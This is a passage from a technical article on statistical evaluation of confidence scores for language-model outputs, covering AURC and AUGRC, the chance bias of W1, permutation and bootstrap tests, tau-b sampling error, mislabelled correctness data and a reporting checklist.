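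Even a perfect order has an AURC above zero if the model makes errors, so raw values are hard to compare between models. In 2025, Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed rescaling AURC between its values for a random and a perfect order, as *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) reports. On that scale, the running example is 57% of the way from random to perfect.

AURC gives great weight to the most confident errors, because an error at the top of the ranking counts in every R_i. Among 1,000 outputs, an error with the highest score adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) considers this effect excessive and proposes AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. This curve divides the number of accepted errors by all N outputs instead of only the accepted ones, so an error at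 the top counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. The paper derives the formula

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)².

For the running example, AUGRC is 0.135, compared with 0.200 for random scores. When we compare confidence scores on the same outputs, AUGRC adds no information beyond AUROC, because p is the same for every score. It is more useful for comparing whole systems, because it improves with both better ranking and higher model accuracy.

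Which of the two calibrated scores from earlier ranks higher depends on the summary used. Both have an AUGRC of 0.150. The one with values of 0.8 and 0.4 has the better AURC, at 0.261 against 0.291, because its most confident half contains fewer errors, but the other has the better Brier score.

AURC also requires care when the scores come from several calibration curves. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) splits its data into five parts and calibrates each separately. According to the paper, the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs, because pooling mixes scores from different calibrations.

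Several recent papers therefore also report performance at specific points on the curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares setting a threshold on a confidence score with using a model trained to decline some questions. Such a model has one fixed coverage, so the paper adjusts the threshold until both methods answer the same share of questions, then compares their risks.

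One can also fix the risk and measure the coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses an algorithm that chooses a threshold from a target risk and an allowed chance of exceeding it. The paper then checks the risk on separate data. In the running example, a risk of at most 0.20 allows a coverage of 0.5, and a risk of at most 0.25 allows 0.8, but ten outputs are too few to guarantee either limit for new outputs.

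## How many labelled outputs are needed, and what should be reported?

The W1 of 0.183 in the running example could easily be due to chance. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten outputs are incorrect. W1 averages 0.130 over all 210, and 35 of them (17%) give 0.183 or more. The tau-b of 0.414 could also easily be due to chance, because 43 of the 210 (20%) give a value at least as far from zero.

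### W1 is positive even for a useless score

If a score is unrelated to correctness, correct and incorrect outputs have the same score distribution, but their cumulative curves still differ a little in any finite sample. W1 adds up the absolute gaps between the curves, so random gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, describe how large these gaps are. In large samples, the gap multiplied by √(mk/(m + k)) behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the area between the curves is then the average absolute height of such a path, divided by the same square root. *Brownian excursion area, Wright's constants in graph enumeration, and other Brownian areas* (2007) gives the mean of that height as ¼√(π/2)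 = 0.313. Hence

average W1 by chance ≈ 0.31 · √(1/m + 1/k).

The distribution function in the same paper also implies that W1 exceeds about 0.58 · √(1/m + 1/k) by chance only 5% of the time.

| Outputs in each group | Average W1 by chance | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.063 | 0.116 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.082 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.037 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The average depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 39 correct and 1,002 incorrect outputs, as for Qwen2.5-72B's vulnerability fixes under exact match, it is 0.051. It would be 0.019 if the same total were split evenly.

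Like W1, the chance value depends on the score's units. For normally distributed scores, it is about 1.3 standard deviations times √(1/m + 1/k). With 500 outputs in each group, an average token probability with a standard deviation of 0.03 would have a chance value of 0.002. A W1 of 0.01 would then be strong evidence of separation, even though a W1 of 0.02 would be no evidence for a score spread evenly from 0 to 1.

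Real separation usually reduces the upward bias but doesn't remove it. The average estimate is never below the true W1, because the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average. When one group clearly dominates the other, the estimated W1 is nearly the difference in sample means, which is an unbiased estimate.

### A permutation test

Real scores are rarely spread evenly, and they often have ties. A permutation test avoids both problems by using the scores themselves to find out what chance would produce:

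1. Compute W1 with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the outputs and leave the scores where they are. The numbers of correct and incorrect outputs stay the same, but any connection with the score is gone.
3. Compute W1 again, and repeat the shuffle many times, say w = 9,999.
4. Count the shuffles with a W1 at least as large as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1).

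The added 1 counts the real labelling, which is one of the possible arrangements. Without it, the p-value can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) criticizes many software packages for allowing this, and says that most published permutation p-values are too small by about 1 divided by the number of permutations. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if every shuffle gives a different labelling and none repeats the real one.

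The average W1 over the shuffles is also worth keeping, because it is the chance value for this dataset. The same shuffles can be used to test tau-b or AUROC.

For scores without ties, Ramdas and colleagues give a version of the Wasserstein test that needs no shuffling. They replace each score in one group with the share of the other group's scores that are no higher, then compare these shares with an even spread from 0 to 1. If the score is uninformative, the result has the same distribution whatever the score's original scale.

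### The sampling error of tau-b

Tau-b has no upward bias when score and label are unrelated, because concordant and discordant pairs are then equally likely and the average is 0. Without tied scores, its standard deviation is

√(2(N + 1)/(3N(N − 1))) ≈ 0.82/√N,

or 0.082 for 100 outputs and 0.025 for 1,041. The share of correct outputs cancels out. The textbook formula for two rankings without ties gives only 0.67/√N, which is too small here because the label is full of ties.

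Ties in the score increase the standard deviation of tau-b, to at most about 1/√N when the score has only two levels. With 100 outputs, a tau-b of 0.18 is therefore significant at the 5% level if no scores are tied (2.2 standard deviations) but not if the score is just "high" or "low" (1.8).

The number of labelled outputs, N, must be about 5.2 divided by the square of tau-b for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a given tau-b at the 5% level.

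| True tau-b | AUROC if 50% are correct | AUROC if 10% are correct | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 130 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 520 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 2,090 |

Measuring separation precisely takes more outputs than detecting it. A 95% interval of ±0.05 around an AUROC near 0.5 requires about 510 outputs if half are correct and about 1,420 if 10% are correct. Higher AUROCs usually require somewhat fewer.

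### Resampling whole problems or repositories

These figures assume that the outputs are independent. They aren't if a model answers each problem several times, or if many of the bugs come from one repository with its own coding style. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

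A bootstrap can take the grouping into account. With 600 repositories, we draw 600 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. We keep all the outputs from each repository drawn and compute AUROC. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions in the same way, because its paraphrases of one question are not independent.

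In the data that Lin and colleagues used, the 1,041 vulnerabilities come from 600 repositories and the 900 review comments from only 199. Taking several items from the same repository multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + (c − 1)r, where c is the number of items per repository and r is the correlation between items from the same one. If r were 0.2, standard errors would grow by about 7% for the vulnerabilities and 30% for the review comments.

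A bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *SteuerLLM*, tested models on 115 German tax law questions, but some categories had only three or four. They warn that bootstrap intervals for such categories can be misleadingly narrow, because the resamples draw on so few different questions.

A further problem for W1 is that the ordinary bootstrap fails, which *Inference for Empirical Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (2016) proves for scores with a limited number of values. When correct and incorrect outputs have the same score distribution, the sample W1 is already above the true value of zero, and resampling adds more random differences. The interval can then lie entirely above zero for a useless score. It is safer to check for separation with a permutation test, and to bootstrap AUROC or the signed difference in means.

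If each question has several answers, shuffling also has to respect that grouping. Shuffling labels only within questions tests whether the score separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question. If labels were shuffled across questions, the result would also reflect whether the score is higher on easy questions.

### Are all the published values significant?

Lin and colleagues leave out their p-values and explain in a footnote that all the results are statistically significant. This is plausible for program repair and code refinement, where every tau-b is at least 0.13, more than four standard deviations from zero, but it can't be true of every vulnerability repair result.

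The weakest results there are for the label based on checks passed. Tau-b for the minimum token probability is as low as 0.00, and with 1,041 fixes it would have to be at least 0.05 to be significant at the 5% level. Even if 0.00 was rounded from 0.005, the p-value is about 0.84, and ties or grouping by repository would make it higher. The lowest tau-b for the sequence-level scores is 0.03, with a p-value of about 0.24. When the label is edit progress, the lowest tau-b for those scores is 0.04, so neither value is significant.

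Under the checks-passed label, W1 for the minimum token probability ranges from 0.02 to 0.08. Between 40% and 73% of the fixes are correct by this label, so a useless score spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have an average W1 of 0.019 to 0.022, and W1 would have to exceed about 0.04 to be significant. The lowest value, 0.02, falls short of that threshold. If the real scores are only half as spread out, the threshold drops to about 0.02 and the lowest value is borderline. The highest value, 0.08, is well above chance in either case.

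The number of tests also matters. Five scores, 14 models and six combinations of task and label give 420 values of tau-b. If no score were related to correctness, about 21 of these values would still be significant at the 5% level. *evalci* corrects the p-values for every comparison made, including any the user might not have reported.

### Comparing two scores on the same outputs

Two confidence scores for the same outputs share the same labels and the same difficult cases, so their estimation errors tend to move together. This makes the difference between them more certain than you would guess from their separate confidence intervals. Suppose two scores have AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.70, each with a standard error of 0.02. Their 95% intervals overlap. But if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.02 · √(2 · (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.013, and the difference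 of 0.04 is about three times that.

In Newson's example, which uses real data on 74 cars, fuel consumption had a tau-a of 0.69 with weight (95% interval 0.60 to 0.77) and 0.59 with engine size (0.48 to 0.71). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference between the two tau-a values was 0.001 to 0.18, which just excludes zero.

To get such an interval from a bootstrap, we compute both AUROCs on each resample and subtract one from the other. Drawing separate resamples for the two scores would lose the pairing. When we compare two models on the same problems, their labels differ, but we can still resample the problems and keep both models' outputs for each problem together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors whenever a paper compares several models.

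### Wrong correctness labels

Labelling more outputs reduces random error but doesn't correct wrong labels. Let α be the share of outputs labelled correct that are actually incorrect, and β the share of outputs labelled incorrect that are actually correct. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the score, each labelled group is a mixture of the two true groups. The gap between the groups' cumulative curves is then multiplied everywhere by 1 − α − β, as are W1 and AUROC − ½.

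How much labelling errors distort the results depends heavily on the model's accuracy. The table assumes a judge that mislabels 10% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones, and a score with a true AUROC of 0.80.

| Truly correct | Labelled correct | 1 − α − β | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.32 | 0.59 |

In the last row, about two thirds of the outputs labelled correct are actually incorrect, because incorrect outputs are so common that 10% of them outnumber the correct ones. If someone carefully rechecks a random sample from each labelled group, we can estimate α and β and divide by the factor to undo the shrinkage.

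This correction doesn't work when labelling mistakes depend on the score, and some labels for code probably have such mistakes. Lin and colleagues call their labels imperfect proxies. Exact match, for instance, rejects correct fixes that differ from the reference. If the model split its probability among several good fixes, the rejected ones may have low scores, which would make the score look better than it is.

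### Significance is not usefulness

With 1,041 outputs, half of them correct, a tau-b of 0.05 is just significant. It corresponds to an AUROC of 0.54. If the scores are normally distributed, accepting only the higher-scoring half raises precision from 50% to about 52.5%, and perfectly calibrated scores would have a Brier score 0.4% lower than that of a constant prediction. With 100,000 outputs, even a tau-b of 0.006 would be significant.

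A large p-value isn't evidence that a score is useless, either. Newson, writing as a statistical referee, says that treating a large p-value as evidence of no effect is the most common mistake he sees in medical papers that use rank tests on small samples. In his example, two lecturers mark the same 17 exam scripts. Their tau-a is 0.35 with a p-value of 0.17, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.69, so strong agreement remains possible. An interval shows both the likely size of the effect and its uncertainty, which a p-value alone does not.

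### What to report

- **Accuracy:** the number of outputs, the share correct, the label used and, if known, its error rate.
- **Distinct scores:** how many there are, and the share of outputs that have the most common one.
- **Order:** tau-b together with AUROC, with ties counted as half.
- **Distance:** W1 together with the standard deviation of the scores, the average W1 after shuffling the labels, and which group has the higher mean.
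- **Intervals:** 95% intervals for AUROC and for paired differences between scores, with the unit of resampling (output, problem or repository).
- **Calibration:** ECE, the Brier score and skill on outputs that played no part in fitting the curve or choosing its settings, along with the model's accuracy on the outputs used for fitting.
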